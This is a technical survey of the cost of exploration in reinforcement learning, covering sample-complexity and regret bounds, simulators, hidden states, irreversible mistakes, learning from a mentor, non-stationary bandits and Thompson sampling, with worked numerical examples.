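Suppose a lock takes H digits in order, with A choices for each. After each digit, a display shows whether the entry is still correct. One wrong digit spoils the attempt, and the only reward comes when the lock opens. Guessing at random takes about A^H attempts on average, which is 10²⁰ for 20 digits with ten choices each.

A learner that keeps records needs at most 181 attempts. It enters the digits it already knows, then tries a new one in the first unknown position. Nine failures leave only one possible digit for that position, so the learner can fail at most 9 × 20 = 180 times. With a simulator, it could start from any position and test the next digit directly, which takes at most 180 queries. A query is a single step and an attempt takes up to 20, so the simulator saves a factor of about 20 at most, while keeping records has already saved a factor of more than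 10¹⁷.

Most methods with guarantees explore through optimism, which means acting as if the uncertain parts of the world were as good as the data allow. Some keep a set of plausible worlds and plan for the best of them. Others add to each action's estimated value a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that action more often. In *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) prove that every method of the first type has an equivalent of the second type, which is usually easier to compute. The bonus also raises the value of earlier actions that lead towards an untried one, so the learner will follow a route of 15 known steps to test something new at the end.

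### Worlds small enough to list

For an MDP with S states and A actions, theorists know almost exactly how much data each kind of access requires. The classic simulator bound uses a discount factor γ, which makes a reward t steps away count only γᵗ as much as one now. A learner with γ = 0.95 effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps ahead. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a new proof of a result that Azar and colleagues published in 2013. To find a policy within ε of the best from every state, any learner needs on the order of

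SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

simulator samples, up to a logarithmic factor.

The cubic dependence on the horizon comes from a pair of worlds that are hard to tell apart. In both, one state gives one unit of reward per step until the learner leaves it for good. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.5, the proof sets the chance of leaving at 1.75% per step in one world and 1.26% in the other. The state's value is 15.0 in the first world and 16.1 in the second, so a learner that knows the value to within 0.5 can tell which world it is in. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error takes about 3,000 samples. If the horizon doubles, the learner must detect a difference in the chance of leaving that is only a quarter as large, and departures are half as common, so each sample provides an eighth of the evidence. The factor SA arises because samples of one action in one state give no information about any other state-action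 pair.

A simple method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every action in every state equally often, records how frequently each next state occurs, and plans as if those frequencies were exact.

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that finding a policy within ε of the best through online exploration takes on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes of H steps each. The bound applies when transition probabilities may change from step to step.

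Their proof hides one slightly better choice among a great many. Take 1,114 states, ten actions and 20 steps:

1. The learner begins in a waiting state, which it can leave on any of the first six steps.
2. It then enters a tree, where three successive choices among ten branches lead to one of 1,000 leaves.
3. At the leaf, it picks one of ten actions and moves to a good state or a bad state, where it stays. The good state pays one unit on each of the last ten steps, and the bad state pays nothing.

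Every combination of departure time, leaf and action leads to the good state half the time, except one, which does so 70% of the time. The best policy therefore earns 7 units per episode and the others earn 5. There are 6 × 1,000 × 10 = 60,000 combinations, and each episode tests only one. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the two-world argument shows that the learner needs about 34 trials of each combination, or about two million episodes in total.

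The same family gives a lower bound of order √(H³SAK) on regret over K episodes. Many algorithms come close to this bound, but until recently all of them had extra factors of log K. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, October 2026) presents the first method that matches the bound up to a constant when K is large enough.

Zamir and colleagues trace the extra factors to the size of the bonus. A standard bonus includes a term of about log K, which protects against bad luck at any point in the run and stays the same however often the learner has tried the action. In their algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, this term shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. The estimates can then fall below the true values, so the learner may neglect a good action for a while. They show that this shortfall grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/(4H) with each step back through the episode, so it no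 more than doubles over the whole episode.

Their full bound is of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)².

With S = 1,000, A = 10 and H = 20, and ignoring constants, the second term is larger than the first until K reaches about 4 × 10²⁰. Until about 3 × 10¹² episodes, the bound is weaker than the trivial limit of 20 units of loss per episode. The result settles how regret grows in very long runs, but for runs of practical length, older methods can still have better guarantees, despite the extra logarithms in their bounds.

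### The same cost in common units

The simulator and online bounds for finding a good policy look different because the first counts transitions and the second counts episodes, and because they make different assumptions about whether the transition probabilities can change within an episode. If the probabilities can change at every step, Chen and colleagues give the number of transitions needed from a simulator as SAH⁴/ε². An online learner needs H³SA/ε² episodes of H transitions each, which is also SAH⁴/ε² transitions. If the probabilities are fixed, both totals fall by a factor of H.

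With S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 20 and ε = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the figures are:

| Transition probabilities | Simulator | Online exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | 80 million transitions | 4 million episodes, or 80 million transitions |
| May differ at each step | 1.6 billion transitions | 80 million episodes, or 1.6 billion transitions |

These figures indicate scale only. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove their bound with a constant of 1/3,456, and their theorem requires ε to be at most H/24, or 0.83 here. The direct calculation for the 1,114-state example still gives two million episodes at ε = 1, so the second row truly requires at least millions of episodes.

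A simulator can still help on particular problems. In the tree example, it would let the learner start at a leaf and test each combination in one step instead of 20. But in the family of problems that Chen and colleagues use for their regret bound, the best action must be learned separately for every step, and an online episode usually provides evidence about many steps at once, so a simulator has little advantage. For worlds with few enough states to list, exploration needs about as many samples as querying a simulator in the worst case. This holds even in the combination lock, where random exploration would be hopeless.

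### When there are too many states to list

All of these bounds grow with S, which is often extremely large. An image of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states. A learner in such a world has to generalise from the states it has seen to new ones.

Theorists often assume that the learner has a list of d numerical features for every state and action, and that the highest total reward obtainable after taking that action is a weighted sum of those features. They call such a problem linearly realizable. The learner doesn't know the weights, but there are only d of them for each step, however many states there are. With 50 features and 20 steps, it has 1,000 numbers to learn.

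A simulator makes this manageable if the best action in every state beats the others by a clear margin. The learner starts with the last step, where only the immediate reward matters. It queries about d well-chosen pairs of states and actions, estimates the weights, and can then predict the value of every action in every state. Because of the margin, rough estimates are enough to pick the best last action everywhere. The learner then moves back one step, queries another set of pairs, and follows each with the best last action. Repeating this for every step takes a number of samples that grows only polynomially with d, H and the inverse of the margin.

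An online learner cannot choose those pairs freely. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) prove in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that it may need a number of episodes exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller, even when the best action is better than the others by a clear margin. Their hard problems have exponentially many actions and a substantial risk of a dead end at each step. The learner can either find the best action by luck or reach the last step, where the rewards give useful evidence. If the chance of a dead end is one quarter per step, an online learner gets through 100 steps about once in three trillion episodes, whereas a learner with a simulator can start at the last step.

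The simulator's advantage depends on the margin, the gap in value between the best action and the next best. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2021) proves that without this margin, even a learner with a simulator may need exponentially many queries. When two actions are nearly equal, small errors in the estimated weights can make the learner pick the wrong one. That mistake affects its estimates for the previous step, and the error can grow with each further step back.

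Online exploration becomes practical again if the transition probabilities and rewards are themselves linear in the features, because the learner can then predict what will happen in states it has never visited. Neu and Pike-Burke list methods for this case with regret of order √(d³H³T) and Hd√T, where T is the total number of steps. Neither bound depends on the number of states S, although the method with the smaller bound must solve a difficult optimisation problem in every episode. What the features describe matters more than how many there are. Features that give a formula for the transitions and rewards are enough for efficient exploration, but features that only give a formula for the best achievable reward may help little.

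### Hidden states

The combination lock was easy to explore because the display showed whether each digit was correct. Without the display, the learner faces a partially observable MDP. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an MDP where the learner receives observations that depend on the state but never sees the state itself.

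Each failed attempt at the blank lock rules out one of the 10²⁰ possible codes and gives no information about the others, so any learner needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts to have an even chance of opening it. The lock has only two states at each step, on track and off track. A problem with few states can therefore still require a huge number of attempts if the learner can't see which state it is in.

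A simulator that accepts the hidden state as an input removes the difficulty. The learner sets the lock to "19 digits correct" and tries different last digits until it opens. It then sets the lock to "18 digits correct" and tries different values for the second-to-last digit, each followed by the last digit it has already found. Working back to the first digit in the same way takes at most 180 tests, even though the simulator still gives no feedback until the lock opens.

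A faint signal can make the lock manageable for an online learner too. Suppose a light comes on after each digit with probability 60% if the entry is correct so far and 40% if it is not. The learner tests a candidate for the first digit by entering it repeatedly and counting how often the light comes on, then does the same for each later digit. About 100 attempts per candidate keep the total chance of error below 5%, so the learner can find all 20 digits in at most about 20,000 attempts.

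### A general measure of the cost of exploring

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) proposed a single measure that covers bandits, visible worlds and hidden ones, in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*. Their decision-estimation coefficient compares the reward that a learner gives up in a round with the information it gains. Let M̂ be the learner's current estimate of the world, p a distribution from which it draws its policy π, and M a possible true world. The coefficient is

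min over p of max over M of E[regret of π in M − λD²(M(π), M̂(π))].

Here M(π) is the distribution of what the learner would observe if it followed π in world M, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much those observations would differ from what the learner expects. λ sets how much lost reward a unit of information offsets. If the coefficient is small, the learner can act in a way that either earns nearly the maximum reward or soon reveals that its estimate is wrong.

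Consider a lock with N possible codes and no display, and let M̂ be the estimate that no code works. If the true code is i, the learner has probability pᵢ of entering it. Its expected regret is 1 − pᵢ, and its expected information is 2pᵢ, because D² equals 2 when two worlds predict opposite results with certainty. The best strategy is to make all codes equally likely, which gives

1 − (1 + 2λ)/N.

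With ten codes, the coefficient reaches zero at λ = 4.5. With 10²⁰ codes, it stays close to one until λ is of order 10¹⁹, so the learner cannot find out that it is wrong without incurring high regret. For an ordinary bandit with k arms, the coefficient falls in proportion to k/λ, so regret grows as √T.

The coefficient gives both upper and lower bounds on regret, but only the upper bound includes a term for estimating which world is the true one. For the linear bandits with 100 features described earlier, the lower bound is therefore too low by a factor of about 10 in regret, or about 100 in the number of trials.

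### Returning to earlier states

Many learners can do more than an online explorer but less than a user of a full simulator. For example, a program can save its state and return to it, but it can't jump to a state it has never reached.

When a task requires surviving a long sequence of risky steps, a learner that can return to saved states can avoid needing exponentially many episodes. In the example with a one-in-four chance of a dead end, a learner that saves its position after each successful step needs about 1.33 tries per step, so it gets through 100 steps in about 133 transitions on average. A learner that must start again after each failure needs an average of about three trillion episodes.

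Saved states help much less with the blank lock. The learner can save its position after ten digits, but it can't tell whether those digits are correct, so it still has to try the possible codes one by one. Returning to a saved state only spares it from re-entering the early digits.

Software tests, games and mathematical searches often let a learner return to an earlier state. Experiments on patients or markets rarely do, and some actions cannot be undone.

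### When the simulator is wrong

The comparison so far assumed a perfect simulator. In practice, someone has to build the simulator or fit it to data, and its errors affect every step of a plan.

Suppose that at each step, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by up to a fraction η, so that a simulated episode and a real one can be matched until they diverge with probability at most η per step. An episode that diverges after step h can differ in reward by at most H − h, if each step pays between zero and one. Adding this up over the episode, the simulated value of a policy can be wrong by at most

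ηH(H − 1)/2.

For H = 20 and η = 1%, that is 1.9 units out of a possible 20. Errors close to this size can occur. For example, a walking robot might earn one unit per step until it falls. If the simulator omits a 1% risk of falling at each step, it predicts 20 units, but the real robot earns 18.2 on average.

A policy chosen in the simulator can be worse than the best real policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one unit requires η to be below 0.26%. Since the bound grows with H², an episode twice as long requires a simulator about four times as accurate.

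Random errors in a simulator fitted to data do much less damage. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, about H³/ε² = 8,000 samples of each action in each state at each step are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. With that many samples and 1,000 equally likely next states, the estimated probabilities will still be off by about 14% in total, and the worst-case formula above would allow an error larger than the maximum reward. But the simulator overestimates some probabilities and underestimates others, so the errors largely cancel when the learner averages over future rewards. Chen and colleagues' analysis adds up only the errors in this average, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. A learner can therefore plan well with a simulator that is inaccurate in many details.

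A systematic error in the simulator, such as leaving out the risk of falling, does not cancel out however long the simulator runs. Only real data can correct it, but a flawed simulator can still greatly reduce how much real data the learner needs.

**Searching near the simulator's answer.** Suppose a simulator of the blank lock has one of the 20 digits wrong. Its code never opens the real lock, but the learner can try every code that differs from it in one digit, which takes at most 180 real attempts instead of up to 10²⁰. If two digits are wrong, there are 15,390 codes to try, and if ten are wrong, about 6 × 10¹⁴.

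A learner can use the simulator to pick ten promising policies, then run each one in the real world. If rewards are at most 20 units per episode, running each policy for about 4,800 episodes is enough to choose, with 95% confidence, one whose average reward is within one unit of the best of the ten. That is 48,000 episodes in total, far fewer than the two million that the tree example requires. But if all ten policies are bad, the learner will still choose a bad one.

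If the simulator is reliable in all but 50 of 1,000 states, and the learner knows which 50 and can reach them, it needs real data only about those 50. By the earlier formula, this takes about a twentieth as many real episodes as exploring all 1,000.

If the learner doesn't know where the simulator is wrong, it has to check it against the real world. An event with a 1% chance takes about 300 trials to show up with 95% probability. A world with 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 steps has 200,000 combinations, so checking each one for such an event missing from the simulator would take 60 million real transitions. That is about a twenty-seventh of the 1.6 billion needed to learn the world from nothing, but it would only detect the missing events. Measuring how likely each one is would take more trials.

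## What if mistakes cannot be undone or the world changes?

The learners in the last section could start again after a bad episode. Many real learners have only one continuous run, in which each mistake affects everything that follows. Most theorems about such runs assume that the learner can always return to where it was before a mistake.

### The cost of finding the way back

The diameter D of an MDP measures how long finding the way back can take. For any two states s and s′, some policy π gets from s to s′ in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these averages:

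D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

A single state that is hard to leave can make D large. If a robot can cross a building in ten steps but needs 1,000 steps on average to get out of the basement, D is at least 1,000.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved in 2010 that for any learner, there is an MDP with diameter D, S states and A actions on which its regret over T steps is at least of order √(DSAT). With ten states, two actions and a million steps, this is about 14,000 units of reward for D = 10 and 141,000 for D = 1,000, ignoring the constant. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists an upper bound of order DS√(AT) on the regret of their algorithm, UCRL2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is ten times the lower bound in the D = 10 example.

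In *REGAL* (2012), Bartlett and Tewari claimed a higher lower bound of order D√(SAT), where D is now the longest expected time to reach the best state. Osband and Van Roy argue in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* that the proof sketch counts some losses more than once. Suppose a mistake sends the learner to a bad state for about D steps, so that it loses about D units of reward. The proof sketch counts this loss for every step until the learner finds the right action. But the learner cannot repeat the mistake while it is stuck in the bad state, so it can make only about T/D such mistakes in T steps.

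Osband and Van Roy conjectured that some algorithm achieves regret of order √(DSAT), up to logarithmic factors. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) and *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) both report such algorithms. The second paper's guarantee is proved only for extremely long runs, of more than 10⁵⁰ steps in a problem with ten states, two actions and a diameter of ten.

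### Two doors

If the learner can enter a state and never leave it, the diameter is infinite and these upper bounds guarantee nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner faces two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives one unit of reward on every later step, and the other leads to a room that gives none. Neither room has an exit.

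A learner that picks the wrong door loses T − 1 units. It has no evidence about the doors beforehand, so it must pick the left one with the same probability p whichever door is bad. Its expected regret is p(T − 1) if the left door is bad and (1 − p)(T − 1) if the right door is. One of these is at least (T − 1)/2, or about 500 units in 1,000 steps and 500,000 in a million. If the learner could leave the room, a wrong first choice would waste only a step or two.

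A learner cannot avoid the problem by refusing to choose. Suppose the hallway gives a reward of half a unit per step and has one door, which may lead to either room. Staying in the hallway loses T/2 units if the room is good, and entering at once loses about T/2 if it is bad. The hallway provides no evidence about the room, so every learner loses at least about T/4 in one of the two worlds. An optimistic learner, as described in the last section, would assume the untried door leads to the good room and open it.

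Even without a trap, a learner may not know whether a better state is unreachable or only hard to reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) compares a world where each try reaches a better state with a small probability ε to one where ε is zero. No number of failed tries can rule out a small enough ε, and the learner loses reward with each further try. So without prior knowledge, no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite.

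### Agents that must try everything

A weaker standard ignores past mistakes and requires only that the learner eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it is. A learner behind the wrong door meets this standard, because nothing better is available to it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this standard is dangerous if an agent must meet it in every environment that a computer program could describe. They assume that the true environment offers no way to keep getting nearly the maximum reward forever.

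Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to press a button. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that the agent presses the button five times and never again.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the true one until the sixth press and then pays the maximum reward for ever. A program could describe this world, so the agent's guarantee must cover it.
3. Without a sixth press, both worlds produce the same observations, so the agent never presses again in the second world either. It misses the maximum reward for ever, which contradicts the guarantee.
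4. The agent must therefore keep pressing the button without end. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying it, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The same argument applies to any behaviour, including long sequences of actions. With probability one, the agent either destroys itself or eventually no longer has recognisable opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities.

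The theorem gives no date for either outcome, so an agent with a limited working life might avoid both. An agent can also give up the guarantee and stop exploring when the expected benefit is too small. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action always gives half a unit of reward. A second action may start giving one unit per step at some unknown time, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it never will. The agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's. Trying the second action at once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the familiar action. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying and never finds out if the second action starts giving rewards at step 200.

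### Asking a mentor

A learning system can also avoid dangerous experiments by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues design an agent that hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) bounds the number of questions such a learner needs. At each step, the learner receives an input described by n numbers, then either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm), and the product of these chances is the probability of getting through the whole run safely. Regret here is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the learner's, and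 the goal is to make it approach zero as T grows.

The learner never observes how risky an action was, so it must generalise from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that using an action the mentor recommended for one input on another input raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the safe action in one section gives no clue about the others. With L = 1, each wrong action can add an average of 0.0025% to the chance of catastrophe. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses in those sections, it acts wrongly about 450,000 times and has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the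 mentor is never at risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps with a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret approaches one, its maximum.

To avoid this result, they also assume that the mentor follows a policy from a known class with finite VC dimension d. The inputs must be somewhat unpredictable, meaning that no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, the class must instead have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

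Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks some questions at random to update the weights. It also asks whenever the mentor has not recommended the proposed action for any sufficiently similar input. The first rule limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the second limits how harmful each one can be. For two actions, the bounds are

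regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · [(d/σ) log T + rⁿ],

up to constants, where r is the largest distance between any two inputs. The number of questions therefore depends on how complicated the mentor's policy might be, how predictable the inputs are, how widely they vary and how many numbers describe them. The last of these matters most.

A later algorithm by Plaut and colleagues needs fewer questions. For a million steps, and considering only the power of T in each bound, the shares of steps with a question are:

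| Numbers describing each input | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten numbers, even the later bound guarantees a share of 10% only after 10²² steps. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need far fewer questions.

The later work also covers MDPs with traps, where the learner must earn reward as well as avoid harm. It compares the learner's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner that enters the wrong room still loses T − 1 units. If the learner's actions add at most ρ to the total risk over the whole run, the expected loss is at most (T + 1)ρ, because the learner can lose at most one unit per step. Since ρ shrinks as T grows, the loss grows more slowly than T. It is at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the same power of T as the bound on questions.

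The guarantee depends on how careful the mentor is, since a learner that matches a reckless mentor is reckless too. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how far each new situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues note that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem and that their method is not ready for practical use.

### Doing nothing when no mentor is available

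*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can always decline to act, which earns a reward of zero. If it acts, it can gain at most one unit but may lose any amount. It starts with a policy that works on familiar inputs, and similar inputs give similar rewards.

Many bandit algorithms try every action once, which can be disastrous in this setting. A single careless trial can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance from familiar inputs infinite. Caution can't always prevent high regret either. If every input is very unfamiliar, the learner must either risk a huge loss or miss every possible gain, and its worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to T.

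The algorithm acts only within a distance of log T from the most familiar input. It divides this region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once the results there show that acting is harmful. A trial can still lose reward, but only a limited amount, because rewards cannot fall too quickly with distance. For any fixed distribution of inputs, average regret per step goes to zero.

Progress can be very slow. If one number describes each input, the main term of the bound is of order T^(2/3)(log T)². If the constant is one, the guaranteed average loss falls below 0.1 per step only after about 10¹² steps. The model also has no permanent traps, since a long enough run can make up for any single loss.

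### When the world changes

Changing conditions cause a different problem: old observations stop being reliable. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study bandits whose average rewards vary over time. They limit the total change to a variation budget V. If μₜ(a) is the average reward of arm a in round t, then

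Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V.

Regret is now the gap between the learner's total reward and that of someone who always picks the arm that is best at that moment. For a fixed number of arms, the worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3)V^(1/3).

The bound comes from repeating the two-world problem. Suppose a million rounds are split into 100 blocks of 10,000, and in each block a coin flip decides which of two arms is better by one percentage point. Each block is too short for the learner to identify the better arm reliably, so it loses on the order of 100 units per block, or 10,000 in total. The rewards change by at most one percentage point between blocks, so V is about 1 and the formula also gives 10,000. If the rewards never changed, the worst-case regret would be of order √T, or 1,000.

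If rewards keep changing at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret bound. The learner's average loss per round then might not fall, no matter how long it runs.

A similar limit applies to measuring one system. Suppose its success rate is near 50% and rises or falls steadily by one percentage point every 1,000 tasks. A tester estimates the current rate by averaging the most recent results. With 100 results, the standard error is 5 points. With 10,000, it is 0.5 points, but the average is about 5 points out of date. The estimate is most accurate with about 1,700 results, which give a standard error of 1.2 points and a lag of 0.9, and adding older results makes it worse. If the rate changed eight times more slowly, the best window would be four times as long and the error half as large.

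Changes in the world can make small improvements impossible to confirm. Telling success rates of 50% and 51% apart takes about 53,000 independent runs, and by then each rate could have moved by dozens of points. Testing the old and new systems on the same tasks at the same time helps if the changes affect both equally. If they don't, which system is better may change before the test is finished.

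*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) analyses three ways to discard old data: restarting at regular intervals, using only a recent window, and gradually reducing the weight of older results. All three match the best possible worst-case regret up to a constant factor. The right rate of forgetting depends on V, which the learner may not know. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) addresses this case by using one bandit algorithm to adjust another. In a simulation, this method had much lower regret than a sliding-window method that did not know V.

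*Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) has a similar condition for AI training. It studies a method that learns which interventions to make in a policy's training runs. The method's regret grows more slowly than time if the value of each intervention is learnable and changes slowly enough to track. A fixed rule's regret can grow in proportion to time if it keeps choosing the wrong intervention.

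The variation budget can exaggerate the difficulty when changes follow a pattern. If one treatment works better on weekdays and another at weekends, V grows every week, but a learner that uses the calendar faces only two ordinary bandit problems. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025) describes a simulated foraging task of this kind. Standard reinforcement-learning methods that ignored the time never reached the best performance, however long they ran. Versions that took the time as an input reached it, but a method designed to anticipate future changes needed far less data.

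## How far can prior knowledge lower the cost of exploration?

A learner usually starts with some idea of what will work. Earlier data, a scientific theory or an expert's opinion can supply a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. With a good prior, the learner tries bad options less often. Bayesian regret, the average regret over the prior, measures how much the learner still loses.

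### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a simple way to use a prior. The method dates from 1933, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses it to choose which variants to test. In each round, the learner draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs, picks the option that would be best in that world, and updates its beliefs based on the result. The probability that it picks an option therefore equals the probability it currently assigns to that option being the best.

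Suppose the doctor with two treatments knows that one cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, but not which is which. She starts with even odds. Each cure multiplies the odds in favour of the treatment she used by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the first patient receives A and recovers, the probability that A is better rises to 54.5%, so she gives the second patient A with that probability. As the evidence builds up, she almost stops using the worse treatment. On average, about 70 patients receive it, so she loses about 7 cures however many patients she treats.

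### How information limits regret

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bound the method's regret by the amount of information the learner lacks at the start. Let A* be the best option. The learner's uncertainty about it is the entropy

H(A*) = −Σ P(A* = a) log P(A* = a).

For 1,000 equally likely options, this is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). The information ratio compares the regret in a round with the information gained in the same round:

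Γₜ = (expected regret in round t)² / (expected information about A* gained in round t).

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the regret incurred for each bit learned about the best option. For the doctor's first patient, the expected regret is 0.05 cures and the expected information is 0.005 nats, so the ratio of squared regret to information is about 0.5.

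If the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, a bound on total regret follows in three steps:

1. The expected regret in round t is at most √(Γgₜ), where gₜ is the information gained in that round.
2. For a given total amount of information, the sum of these square roots is largest when every round provides the same amount. Over T rounds, regret is therefore at most √(ΓT(g₁ + … + g_T)).
3. The learner cannot gain more information about A* than it lacked at the start, so the gains add up to at most H(A*).

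This gives

Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ · H(A*) · T).

The value of Γ depends on how much one option's result reveals about the others. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove these limits for Thompson sampling:

- **Unrelated options:** Γ is at most k/2, where k is the number of options.
- **Linear rewards:** Γ is at most d/2 if each option's average reward is a weighted sum of d known features. A trial of one option then provides evidence about the weights, and so about every option.
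- **Full feedback:** Γ is at most 1/2 if the learner sees after each round what every option would have earned, as an investor does with share prices.

The proofs use the fact that Thompson sampling picks only options that might be best. Its expected regret is high only if learning that an option is best would greatly raise the reward expected from it. In that case, the option's actual reward is good evidence about whether it is best.

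Some problems lie between these cases. Suppose a manager funds 10 of 100 projects each year, and her reward is their average return. If she sees only the average, Γ is at most 50 by the linear limit. If she sees each funded project's return, and the returns are independent, Γ is at most 0.5. Seeing the individual returns therefore reduces the number of rounds needed for a given guarantee by a factor of 100.

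### A thousand options

For 1,000 options with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives these figures:

| What the learner knows | Γ | H(A*) in nats | Regret bound for a million rounds | Rounds that guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every option is equally likely to be best | 500 | 6.9 | 58,800 | 345,000 |
| Some options are much likelier to be best | 500 | 1 | 22,400 | 50,000 |
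| Rewards are linear in 10 features | 5 | 6.9 | 5,880 | 3,450 |
| Both of the last two | 5 | 1 | 2,240 | 500 |
| Full feedback | 0.5 | 6.9 | 1,860 | 345 |

With 1,000 options, cutting the prior entropy from 6.9 nats to 1 lowers the regret bound by a factor of about 2.6, while knowing that rewards are linear in 10 features lowers it by a factor of 10. An entropy of 1 nat already reflects a strong belief, equivalent to being 90% sure that one particular option is the best and dividing the other 10% equally among the remaining 999.

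Ruling options out lowers the regret bound far more than treating them as unlikely. A learner left with three equally likely options has about the same entropy, 1.1 nats. But Thompson sampling never tries an option with no chance of being best, so k is 3 and Γ is at most 1.5. The regret bound for a million rounds falls to about 1,280.

All of these figures are upper bounds, so a smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean that actual regret has fallen. Even for the doctor, whose Γ is at most 1, the bound for 1,000 patients is 26 cures, nearly four times the number she actually loses.

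### How much regret is unavoidable?

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, show that with k options and T rounds, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most 14√(kT) for any prior. They also cite a lower bound of √(kT)/20 on the Bayesian regret of every algorithm under some prior. The usual hard prior makes one option, chosen uniformly at random, slightly better than the rest. With 1,000 options and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 1,580 units, compared with the 58,800 in the table.

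A strong belief cannot remove all of this loss. Suppose a learner is 90% sure that one option is the best, and otherwise faces the hard prior over the other 999. Even if it were told whether that option was best, it would still face the hard problem one time in ten, so its regret is at least a tenth of the regret on the hard problem alone, or about 158 units.

In 2014, Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depended on the prior. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, provide one by applying Fano's inequality to regret. For the hardest prior with entropy H, regret is at least of order

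√(kTH / log k).

The bound applies to any learner that eventually finds the best option. It is smaller than Russo and Van Roy's upper bound by a factor of √(log k), which is 2.6 for 1,000 options. The table shows the same reduction when the entropy is cut to 1 nat. Ignoring constants, the theorems therefore leave open whether regret under the hardest prior with 1 nat of entropy is lower than under the hardest prior of all by a factor of 2.6, or is the same.

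A related bound shows that if a learner obtains at most R bits of information about which of k options is best, its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least of order √(kT log₂ k / R). With 1,000 options, identifying the best one takes about 10 bits, and the bound for a learner that obtains only one bit is about 3.2 times the bound for one that obtains all 10. A learner that obtains no information loses a constant amount per round on average.

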